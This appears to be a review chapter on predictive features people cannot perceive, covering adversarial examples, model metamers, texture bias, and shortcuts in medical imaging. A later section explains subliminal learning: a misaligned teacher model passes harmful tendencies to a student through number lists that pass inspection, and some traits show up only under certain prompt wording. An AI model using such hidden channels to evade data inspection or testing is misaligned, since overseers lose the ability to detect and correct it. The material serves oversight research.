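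Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training and not "real" features. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because a feature that helps a network label new photographs is predictive even if networks trained in other ways don't use it. But the finding undermines the idea that photographs contain one set of predictive features, invisible to people, that any good model will find. A researcher who has identified such features in one model can't assume that a model trained in another way has the same ones.

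### How invisible are the changes?

Ilyas and colleagues argued that people could not see their alterations because the alterations were small, but they reported no experiment with human viewers. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested people and found that they could often anticipate how a machine would label adversarial pictures, including some that looked like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) attributed much of this agreement between people and machines to educated guesses from superficial features such as color, which were easier to make because people chose from a short list of answers. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell nearly to chance.

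Many of the pictures in that debate were synthetic or had obvious changes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used much smaller changes. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. Both copies might show an omelet, with one altered to make networks label it "cat" and the other to make them label it "truck". People were asked to choose the more catlike picture in some blocks of trials and the more trucklike one in others. Their answers changed with the question, so they were not simply choosing the more distorted picture.

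When each color value changed by at most 2 steps out of 255, people gave the answer that the networks predicted on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the alterations gave that answer on 85.3%. The effect on people grew with the size of the changes, up to 16 steps. In another experiment, people saw an altered picture next to a control, to which the researchers had added the same alteration flipped left to right. People again tended to choose the same picture as the networks.

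These alterations therefore fail the strict test for an imperceptible feature, which requires people to perform at chance. Yet 52% is so close to chance that one person would need about 2,400 trials to show reliably that they weren't guessing. Veerabadran and colleagues could detect the effect only by pooling the answers of hundreds of people. An impression this weak would give almost no help to an overseer looking at a single picture. Reporting how well people do at each size of change is more informative than calling a feature visible or invisible.

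The mismatch also varies with the model's design. Veerabadran and colleagues compared alterations made with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a picture, and a self-attention network, which can compare distant parts of it directly. People found the self-attention network's alterations more persuasive, and these tended to follow the edges of objects. All these experiments tested deliberate alterations, so they did not measure whether people can detect non-robust features at the strength they have in ordinary photographs.

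### Model metamers

Adversarial examples look the same to people but different to a model. Researchers have also studied the reverse, inputs that a model treats as the same but people find completely different. The idea comes from color vision research, where *metamers* are lights that look identical despite containing different wavelengths. To a person, the hummingbird experimenters' mixture of ultraviolet and red is a metamer of pure red.

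In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks that process images or sounds. They gave a network a natural picture and recorded its activity at one stage. Then they gradually adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. They kept a result as a metamer only if the match was far closer than for two unrelated pictures and the network gave both inputs the same label. Because each later stage depends on the one before, the match carried through to the network's output.

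About 20 people in each experiment sorted the pictures into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They could usually recognize metamers made from early stages. Their accuracy fell nearly to chance for the last stages, while the networks recognized the metamers as well as the original pictures. This happened with all ten standard image networks in the first two experiments. Two speech-recognition networks gave a similar result. People choosing among 793 words could identify few of the late-stage metamers, which sounded like noise. Metamers from networks trained without labels were no easier for people to recognize, so human labels are not the cause.

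Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks, which, like people, generally failed to recognize the late-stage ones. The metamers that were hardest for people to recognize were mostly also the hardest for other networks. Each network therefore seems to be insensitive to some differences that matter both to people and to other networks. Like the results of Li and colleagues, this counts against the idea that all image networks process images in the same nonhuman way.

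People might have similar quirks, but nobody can check by making metamers for a person, because the method requires access to everything the system computes. Feather and colleagues doubt that such quirks are unavoidable, since some changes to a network's training or design greatly reduced them. Adversarial training made late-stage metamers easier to recognize, though still harder than natural pictures. But among adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not reliably have more recognizable metamers, so the two kinds of mismatch are at least partly separate.

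Metamers are weaker evidence for premise 1 than the relabeling experiment. They show that a network can represent noise as if the noise were a bear, but they don't show which features the network uses when it processes an image of an actual bear.

### Texture and shape

People and models also differ in how much they rely on features that people can see. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced a test with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People strongly favor the shape when naming the object. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture on 70 to 80% of trials.

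This result shows that people and networks give different weights to the same visible evidence, so it supports neither premise 1 nor premise 2. It doesn't explain the metamers either. Training on pictures with scrambled textures makes networks rely more on shape, but when Feather and colleagues tested networks trained this way, people found the networks' metamers just as hard to recognize.

Researchers now question the test. *Visual Anagrams* found that removing texture from the background of the test pictures raised the same network's shape score. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) measured the use of shape and texture separately instead of making them compete. It found that more accurate networks made more use of both, which a test of preference can't show. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original conclusion for convolutional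 networks, using controlled tests that suppress particular features.

### What tests from 2025 and 2026 show

The early experiments mostly used older convolutional networks. Newer tests suggest that some of the differences between people and models have shrunk and that others depend on how researchers measure them.

*Natural Jammers* (2026) provides evidence that non-robust features affect standard classifiers even without an attacker. It identifies unaltered photographs on which adversarially trained classifiers do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard classifiers' errors to misleading non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features can help classifiers predict, but a feature that helps on most photographs can still lead a classifier to the wrong answer on some.

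*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that late-stage metamers of single networks remain unrecognizable, but that a picture matched to several networks at once could look natural and recognizable. This fits the earlier finding that much of the strangeness is specific to each network. The search method also matters. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different way of finding pictures that a network treats as equivalent, and other networks recognized the late-stage pictures much more easily than metamers. That comparison doesn't show what people would recognize. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the metamer method beyond images and sounds to networks that process graphs.

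How much a model relies on texture depends on how it was trained. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks favored texture, while networks trained with guidance from language shifted markedly toward shape. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), models trained to generate pictures relied more on shape than conventional classifiers did, although the balance varied considerably between kinds of object.

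Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, also show some preference for shape. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, gave three such models a few examples of a new category and tested how they extended it. The models generally relied on shape more than color, especially when the examples were pictures rather than descriptions, though the strength of the preference varied. The study compared shape with color, so it doesn't show how the models would choose between shape and texture.

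A model that prefers shape doesn't necessarily perceive shapes as people do. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested leading models of the time on matching shapes and textures across different scenes. The models scored well below people. They did much better with the outlines of familiar objects than with abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect on both. In this test the mismatch was reversed, because people could easily see what the models missed. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the gap may now be smaller.

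## Medical images: real signal, shortcut or artifact

The experiments on photographs did not settle whether the features people can't see belong to the objects in the pictures or only to how networks process the pictures. Medical images allow a stricter test, because a patient's record contains many facts that doctors don't try to read from a scan. Researchers can train a model to predict one of these facts, check its answers against the record, and ask doctors to try the same task.

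### Sex from photographs of the retina

A fundus photograph shows the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Its visible features include blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (a small pit that provides the sharpest vision). Eye doctors examine fundus photographs for signs of disease, but they did not know until 2018 that the images also reveal a patient's sex. That year, Poplin and colleagues trained a network on about 1.8 million of these photographs and reported an AUC of 0.97 for predicting sex.

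The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network gives 1.

Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then came close to the original result using software that requires no programming. They trained a model on 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study. The model reached an AUC of 0.93 and classified 86.5% of new photographs correctly.

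In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what a network uses to tell men's eyes from women's, and to teach it to doctors. They trained their own network on a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes. With so little data, it reached an AUC of only 0.66 on photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another. They then used two visualization techniques. One highlights the areas of a photograph that most affect the output. The other gradually changes a photograph to make the network more confident that it shows a man's eye, or a woman's. The "male" versions gained extra tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs stood out more sharply.

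The team turned these impressions into 14 measurable differences to test. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up in another 400. The difference in optic disc size did not last, as men's discs were larger by 0.71 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs but by only 0.12 in the next 400. In the five differences that remained, men's vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more nodes, and covered more of the upper quarter of the retina nearest the temple, and the ring around the optic disc was darker in men.

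Twenty-six ophthalmologists then looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and tried to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. Thirty-one people who had never worked with such photographs scored 52.0%. Everyone then had a lesson of about 15 minutes on the new cues, including 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterward the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%.

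This is a forced-choice test on unaltered images, which the research on adversarial pictures lacked. Before the lesson, the retinal features met the strict definition of an imperceptible predictive feature, but the lesson showed that people had merely overlooked some of them. Delavari and colleagues compare the task to sorting day-old chicks by sex. Professionals take years to master this through practice, but beginners learned it quickly once someone explained which feature to look at.

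Most of the signal remains unexplained, however. People's accuracy at choosing between a man's photograph and a woman's is equivalent to a model's AUC, so their 66% can be compared with the model's 0.97, although the photographs were different. The strongest of the five cues, the number of nodes, differed between the sexes by 0.30 standard deviations in the set of 400. If the counts follow a bell curve, a person who counted nodes perfectly would choose correctly in about 58% of pairs. Using all five cues would raise this to about 65% if they were independent, but probably less in practice, because three of them describe the same network of vessels. A model with an AUC of 0.97 must therefore be using much more information than these cues provide.

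Other researchers started from measurements that eye doctors already make. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that combining several of these, including vessel angles and the shape of the optic disc, predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Delavari and colleagues object that this work tested about 40 measurements on the same photographs without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A more recent study, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still calls the features behind the networks' predictions elusive.

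### Recorded race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays in three large American collections. On new patients from the same collections, the AUCs for identifying Asian, Black and White patients ranged from 0.97 to 0.99. The team treats race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one. A network that predicts it must therefore use something that correlates with the category in these populations, either in patients' bodies or in how hospitals take the images.

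The obvious explanations accounted for little. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65.

The team then degraded the images. A low-pass filter blurs an image by removing fine detail, and performance dropped only when the blurring was severe. A high-pass filter keeps edges and texture but removes the broad pattern of light and dark. Networks trained on high-pass filtered images still performed well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. In other tests, added noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Performance was better than chance even on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels. When the team divided the X-ray into nine squares, one square was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image, and removing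 any one square made little difference.

The evidence about what people can perceive is weaker here than for the retina. Gichoya and colleagues cite a widespread belief among radiologists that the task is almost impossible, but they do not report a forced-choice test. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a method for describing differences between sets of medical images in words, adds that clinicians are not trained to infer race from X-rays. The ophthalmologists hadn't been trained to infer sex from retinal images either, and 15 minutes of teaching changed their scores. The high-pass images are better evidence of a perceptual mismatch because people could see no anatomy in them.

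An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues found a smaller effect, with an AUC of only 0.66 for predicting race from the X-rays of 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that how the network was pretrained on other datasets lowered its score, but they could not get the data to check.

### Three kinds of predictive feature

A feature can predict correctly without being a property of the patient. The philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses this problem in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). Researchers had been arguing over whether the features behind adversarial examples were real patterns or random noise. Buckner adds a third possibility, the *artifact*, a systematic and reproducible pattern that arises when an instrument or a processing method interacts with the world. In lens flare, for example, bright spots in a photograph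 reliably indicate a strong light near the edge of the frame, but the spots are not in the scene itself.

Mathematics supplies another of Buckner's examples, the Gibbs phenomenon. A signal that jumps from −1 to 1 can be approximated by adding smooth waves:

(4/π) · ( sin *x* + (sin 3*x*)/3 + (sin 5*x*)/5 + … ).

Just after the jump, the sum overshoots to about 1.18 instead of 1. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never eliminates it. The overshoot's position is good evidence of where the jump is, but its height gives the wrong value for the signal. Buckner suggests that doctors could use an overshoot of this kind to help separate the phases of a heartbeat, but that using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause serious mistakes. Whether to use an artifact depends on the purpose and on knowing where it comes from.

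Buckner contrasts artifacts with real patterns that humans can't perceive, such as the extra colors that animals with four types of cone see in plumage. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, an earlier version of the argument, says that some features people find inscrutable may be available only to "alien" perception and cognition. Artifacts can also be predictive, so predictive success alone can't distinguish them from such features.

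This difficulty is related to an older puzzle about which features to trust. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet everyone expects those first examined after *t* to be green. Willard Van Orman Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice features that had helped their ancestors survive, but this reason for trust does not extend to neural networks. Buckner thinks that non-human features might still be good for science, and that nobody can decide this without a theory of the artifacts that deep learning produces.

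A *shortcut*, by contrast, can be a real property that people see easily. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) examined a network that predicted low hemoglobin, a sign of anemia, from photographs of the outside of the eye. Thicker eyeliner raised the network's predicted probability of low hemoglobin. Low hemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the team's experts thought the network was detecting who wears makeup. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models meant to detect COVID-19 that had learned to identify which institution an image came from. A feature can also be both an artifact and a shortcut, as when a model identifies a hospital by its scanner's characteristic noise.

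*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes the "actually smart Hans" problem, the opposite of the case of the horse Clever Hans. A network succeeds through features that hold up across large bodies of data and are useful for science, but that researchers cannot recognize and have no concept for. Researchers can then predict more than they understand. Boge's example is SciNet, a network trained to predict the motion of a pendulum. Two of its internal units came to track the spring constant and the damping, the two quantities that a physicist would use. Researchers could see this only because they already knew which quantities to plot against the units' activity, and in a less familiar field they would not know.

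The full problem requires a concept gap, and neither medical case clearly shows one. The retinal cues found so far can be described in ordinary terms, and the rest are unidentified but may also be describable.

### New hospitals and new instruments

A shortcut tied to one hospital should stop working at another, and an artifact of one machine should disappear with a different kind of machine.

Korot and colleagues tested their retinal model on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where staff used a different camera and many patients had eye disease. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Disease accounted for most of the drop, since accuracy was 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% for the rest. The test was small, and some patients may have been in both datasets.

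In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict sex from fundus photographs and from optical coherence tomography, which measures light reflected from different depths to produce a cross-section of the retina instead of a surface view. The networks reached an AUC of 0.80 on fundus photographs, 0.84 on single cross-sections and 0.90 on full three-dimensional scans. An artifact of the fundus camera could not produce the tomography results. They are strong evidence that men's and women's retinas differ, although the networks may rely on different features in the two kinds of image.

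Networks trained on one of the three X-ray collections also predicted race in images from another collection, taken at a different hospital, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98. Separate networks trained on chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand predicted race with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.96. Performance remained high when Gichoya and colleagues used images from a single machine or a single hospital location. These findings make it less likely that the networks relied on a quirk of one scanner.

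These results are weaker evidence against a shortcut that comes from a practice many hospitals share. Gichoya and colleagues argued that in two of their collections everyone went through the same imaging process, "presumably independently of race". Lang and colleagues, who also used X-rays from the MIMIC database in Boston, found otherwise. Staff usually take a chest X-ray from back to front with the patient standing, but if the patient is too ill to leave the bed, they take it from front to back with a portable machine. In the Boston data, the ratio of White to Black patients was higher among the front-to-back images. A network that recognized the type of view would therefore have a small clue to race.

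Buckner treats the network as an instrument too, one that researchers can vary. He recommends *triangulation*, which means applying many different learning methods to the same data and giving more credit to features that keep appearing. Gichoya and colleagues got similar AUCs from three network designs, but the designs may still have used different features. Buckner also warns that researchers who don't know which settings produce which artifacts won't know what to vary. They could start by comparing networks trained with and without labels, since Li and colleagues found that non-robust features in photographs were much less useful to networks trained without labels.

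### Removing the suspected cue

Particle physics offers an example of a successful removal test. Boge describes an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2018), who trained a network to recognize a hypothetical particle in simulated data. They reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished the two kinds of event. This reduced the network to guessing in one version of the simulation. In another, they also had to remove the information about the directions in which electrons and positrons scattered. When removing a short list of known quantities leaves a network guessing, researchers have good reason to think they know what it used.

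No removal of a suspected cue has sharply reduced models' ability to identify race from X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues clipped the brightest parts of the image to hide the bones, and the AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95. Restricting the test to X-rays with no sign of disease also made little difference. Training on data with an equal distribution of diseases did produce a large drop, to an AUC of 0.75, but balancing a collection in this way may also leave fewer images to learn from.

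The networks may still use cues that they can do without. If one-ninth of an image is enough, the image contains the information many times over, and removing one copy leaves the others. Training a new network on filtered images shows what information the images still contain, not what the original network relied on.

By contrast, Lang and colleagues changed one property of the image at a time. They trained an image generator alongside a classifier that identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96. They then searched for adjustments to the generated X-rays that shifted the classifier's output, and asked a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists to interpret them. Of the three adjustments that stood out, making the bones more conspicuous raised the predicted probability that a patient was Black, while increasing the volume of the upper lungs or raising the collarbones lowered it.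 The panel judged the lungs and collarbones to be probable confounders, meaning outside factors that happen to be linked to race in the data. Raised collarbones are typical of bedside images, so they may only have indicated the type of view.

Bones affect one classifier's predictions, even though other classifiers can predict race without most of the bone signal. Both results can be true if an X-ray contains many overlapping signals of race.

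*RadDiff* trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, with equal numbers from Asian, Black and White patients, and then compared the images of White and Asian patients. It concludes that the ability to predict race is "largely driven by non-biological confounders", and links this to earlier work by Lotter on how staff acquire the images. Comparing groups of images can show that such a cue is available, but to learn how much of the accuracy depends on it, researchers have to equalize the cue and measure how far the AUC falls. On present evidence, acquisition explains an unknown part of the X-ray result, and the single-machine results make it doubtful that it explains all of it.

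Retinal researchers have mostly removed rival explanations in advance. Delavari and colleagues excluded diseased eyes so that the network could not use sex differences in disease rates. In a later study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues matched the men and women on age, ethnicity and disease severity. A more direct test would also match them on the five verified cues. Those cues are weak, so a network trained on a very large collection would probably lose little accuracy.

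### Looking for a cause

A feature is easier to trust when researchers can explain how the predicted fact leads to the pattern in the image. For the retina, they can explain this only in part. Korot and colleagues cite studies that found sex differences in the thickness of the retina and of the choroid, the layer of vessels behind it. Some researchers suggest that sex hormones affect blood flow in the eye, but there is no consensus.

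Lang and colleagues' classifier treated more visible choroidal vessels as a sign of a male eye, the opposite of what earlier research suggested. The panel suspected that the men and women in the data differed in nearsightedness or retinal pigmentation. If so, the vessels are real anatomy, but the classifier is partly using them as a shortcut, because their visibility reflects one of those differences rather than sex itself.

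The physical part of the explanation is clearer for X-rays. Denser bone absorbs more radiation and stands out more, and studies report differences in average bone density among racial groups. Lang and colleagues decline to say why these differences exist, and they stress that an association with race is not evidence of a biological cause. Nutrition, other environmental exposures and unmeasured factors could all contribute.

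### What an overseer should do

The tests point to different responses:

| What the tests find | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The feature works at new hospitals and with other instruments, and researchers can explain its cause | Real signal | Keep it, and record where it fails |
| Accuracy drops when the patient mix changes or when researchers equalize the suspected cue | Shortcut | Remove it by changing the data or the training |
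| The feature changes with the scanner, the processing or the network design | Artifact | Correct the processing, or keep the feature once its origin is understood |
| The feature predicts well, but nobody can identify it | Undecided | Limit its use and check errors for each group of patients |

Most of the evidence suggests that models predicting sex from retinal images use a real signal, possibly mixed with a shortcut. An overseer could keep the feature but should not rely on it for eyes with disease at the fovea. Korot and colleagues acknowledge that predicting sex has no clinical use. The practical value is in applying the same methods to diseases that doctors cannot yet see in the retina, where an unexplained feature would affect treatment.

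The race result shows that the right response also depends on the task. Bone density may be a real property of the patient, but a model that uses it to infer race, and then uses race to decide who has pneumonia, is taking a shortcut. Gichoya and colleagues warn that radiologists would not notice such a model making more errors for one group, because they can't see race in the image and often don't have that information. The experiments show that networks can easily learn to identify race, but not that diagnostic models use it. The paper also cites earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly labeled Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients.

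Removing the shortcut may be difficult. Lang and colleagues suggest training separate models for the two types of view, and *RadDiff* recommends rebalancing the data and standardizing how staff take the images. Both measures address differences in how images are taken, but they would not remove differences in patients' bodies. Gichoya and colleagues think it could be impossible to remove all information about race from medical images. They recommend testing every model for unequal errors and designing it to produce equal results across groups. A hospital can test for unequal errors without knowing what the network detects, as long as it records patients' race and someone thinks to compare the groups.

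## Signals in text that readers do not notice

Text written by a language model can carry patterns that readers miss and that another model learns from. Language models still seem less likely than image classifiers to use features that people cannot perceive, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote, and a person can read every word or number they receive.

### Learning a trait from lists of numbers

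Developers often train a new language model, the *student*, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the *teacher*. This process, called distillation, can produce a cheaper version of the teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student may also acquire traits of the teacher that the training text never mentions. They named the effect *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

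Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed the same basic procedure with models that anyone can download:

1. They gave the teacher a standing instruction to love cats, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that was badly formatted or contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They trained the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
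4. They asked the student 50 differently worded questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

In experiments by Cloud and colleagues with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The figure was 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite, so training on numbers alone does not create the preference. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. When the teacher was misaligned, meaning that it tended toward harmful behavior, its student gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed all numbers with negative associations.

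Cloud and colleagues also tried to find the trait in the data by asking other language models to judge the number lists, and by putting the lists into a model's prompt as examples instead of training on them. Neither method identified the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). A model that reads the numbers therefore does no better than a person at finding the trait, and only training on them passes it on. These checks used models as judges, but the strict definition of an imperceptible feature requires a forced-choice test with people.

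The trait is hard to find partly because a single list contains very little of it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next number and then draws one at random. The teacher's trait shifts these probabilities slightly, and random variation in the draws hides the shift in any short list. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) compared students trained only on the drawn numbers with students trained on the teacher's full probabilities. Students trained on the full probabilities could recover the change in the teacher from a few hundred texts, while sampling error still limited the others.

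### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain how meaningless text can transmit a trait. It concerns a teacher model and a student model that start with the same weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a simplified version.

Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let *J* be a matrix that records how much each output moves when each weight changes slightly. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step to close this gap, its weights move in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To find out whether this step goes toward the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

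Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. It moves the student partly toward the teacher whenever Δ affects the outputs the student copies. This holds for any inputs, including random numbers. But if the student starts with different weights, the gap between the outputs also reflects every other difference between the two models, and the argument no longer works.

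The theorem covers only a small first step. Zhang and Chen point out that it does not guarantee later steps will continue in the right direction, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting point.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a teacher and a student network, each with ten outputs for handwritten digits and a few extra outputs that stand for nothing. As the teacher learns to classify digits, its extra outputs also change because they depend on the same earlier layers. The student then sees only random noise and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs. Afterward it can classify real digits far better than chance, although it has never seen one. In Zhang and Chen's version, which had six extra outputs, most students came close to the teacher's accuracy.

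Students learned much less of a teacher's hidden trait when they could copy only its ordinary answers. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to classify digits correctly but to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. The students copied its outputs for digits only. Small conventional networks made the clothing error about 41% as often as the teacher, and convolutional networks almost never did. How much of a hidden trait a student can learn therefore depends on how much the trait affects the outputs the student copies.

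The theorem does not directly cover the experiments that only instructed the teacher to love an animal, because an instruction leaves the weights unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these cases in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They compared the teacher's internal activity under the instruction with its activity under a neutral one. The average difference is a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that pushes a model toward the trait when added to its activity. Training on the numbers the teacher generated gave the student a closely aligned vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, its students acquired almost none of the trait.

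This explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to one of the models never made it prefer that animal, and its students did not acquire the preference either.

### How well the result has held up

Several teams have reproduced subliminal learning, but the effect depends on the details of training. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. Hadley and Gultepe trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with different settings, and some of the resulting student models named the target animal almost every time.

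The effect can also depend on the wording of the test. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with a standing instruction that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. When the instruction called it Qwen, it mentioned them in only 0.9%, compared with 8.9% for the original model. An overseer who tested the student only with the second instruction would have missed its preference for wolves, like the tester who used only prompts from 2023.

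Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary for the effect.

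Tang and colleagues also tested the claim that teacher and student must be the same model. Cloud and colleagues had seen the effect mainly in matching pairs. Tang and colleagues trained many students on number lists from Pythia and from another family of small models, OLMo. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
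|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lowest of these percentages is well above chance. A shared origin is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference when the student learns from number lists. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the students' general language ability worsened.

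In a second set of experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, with no consistent advantage for matching pairs. These probabilities included those for animal names, and when Tang and colleagues left the names out, transfer fell sharply. Between two Pythia models of different sizes, it almost vanished in one direction. Much of this transfer seems to depend on words whose meaning both models share.

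They also looked for the signal in the numbers themselves. They tallied how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random in those proportions. The new lists kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across lists sharply reduced the effect in a larger model, so the signal does not take the same form everywhere. When the signal is in the frequencies, a person with a spreadsheet could detect that something had changed, but could not tell from the tally that the change had anything to do with elephants.

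### Signals about the world and signals tied to a model

Any animal that sees ultraviolet light can learn something about a flower from its ultraviolet markings. Any information in the number lists from these experiments is about the model that wrote them, not about cats or owls.

Hadley and Gultepe consider two ways in which a trait might affect the numbers. The connection might be meaningful, for example if a cat-loving model wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Or it might be an accident of how the model's weights are arranged. They added random noise to the weights, using the same altered model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful connection and create more accidental ones. The noise strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This suggests that the signal is at least partly accidental, which fits the finding that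 unrelated models learn little from the numbers. Blank and colleagues likewise found that a model's own steering vector helped it predict its own biased text much more reliably than text from another model.

Training an unrelated model on the same data is a practical way to tell the two kinds of signal apart. If that model learns the same thing, the signal is probably about something in the world. If only models closely related to the one that wrote the text learn it, the signal is tied to one model family. The difference is one of degree, as the small transfers between Pythia and OLMo show. The non-robust features in photographs fall in between, because their usefulness to another network depends on how that network was trained.

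Subliminal learning therefore only loosely supports premise 1, that models use predictive features people cannot perceive. The lists contain evidence of the teacher's trait, but the student becomes more like the teacher rather than using that evidence to answer a question correctly. There is also no concept gap, since "prefers owls" is easy to understand. Subliminal learning more strongly supports premise 4, that what an inspection misses can matter for safety. A developer could check every line of the training data, find only numbers, and still end up with a student that gives harmful answers.

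Inspecting the student might reveal the trait even when inspecting the data does not. Hadley and Gultepe examined how training had changed their students' internal activity and which words the change favored. The words included "Cats" and "Dogs" when they had biased the teacher with a steering vector. When they had used an instruction instead, most of the words had no clear connection to the animal, although these students acquired the preference at least as well.

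### Guessing who wrote a text

Ordinary prose also contains information that readers rarely use. Word choice, sentence length, subject matter and punctuation habits can indicate a writer's age, background or even identity. Readers can see these cues, but most are weak, and there are too many for a person to weigh together.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites several studies that found language models can infer attributes of writers from text on a large scale. In its own experiment, six leading models misjudged a case in which the writer's age did not fit the stereotype, which is a reason to be wary of such inferences. The models seem to have relied on what is typical of an age group, which works well on average but fails for unusual writers.

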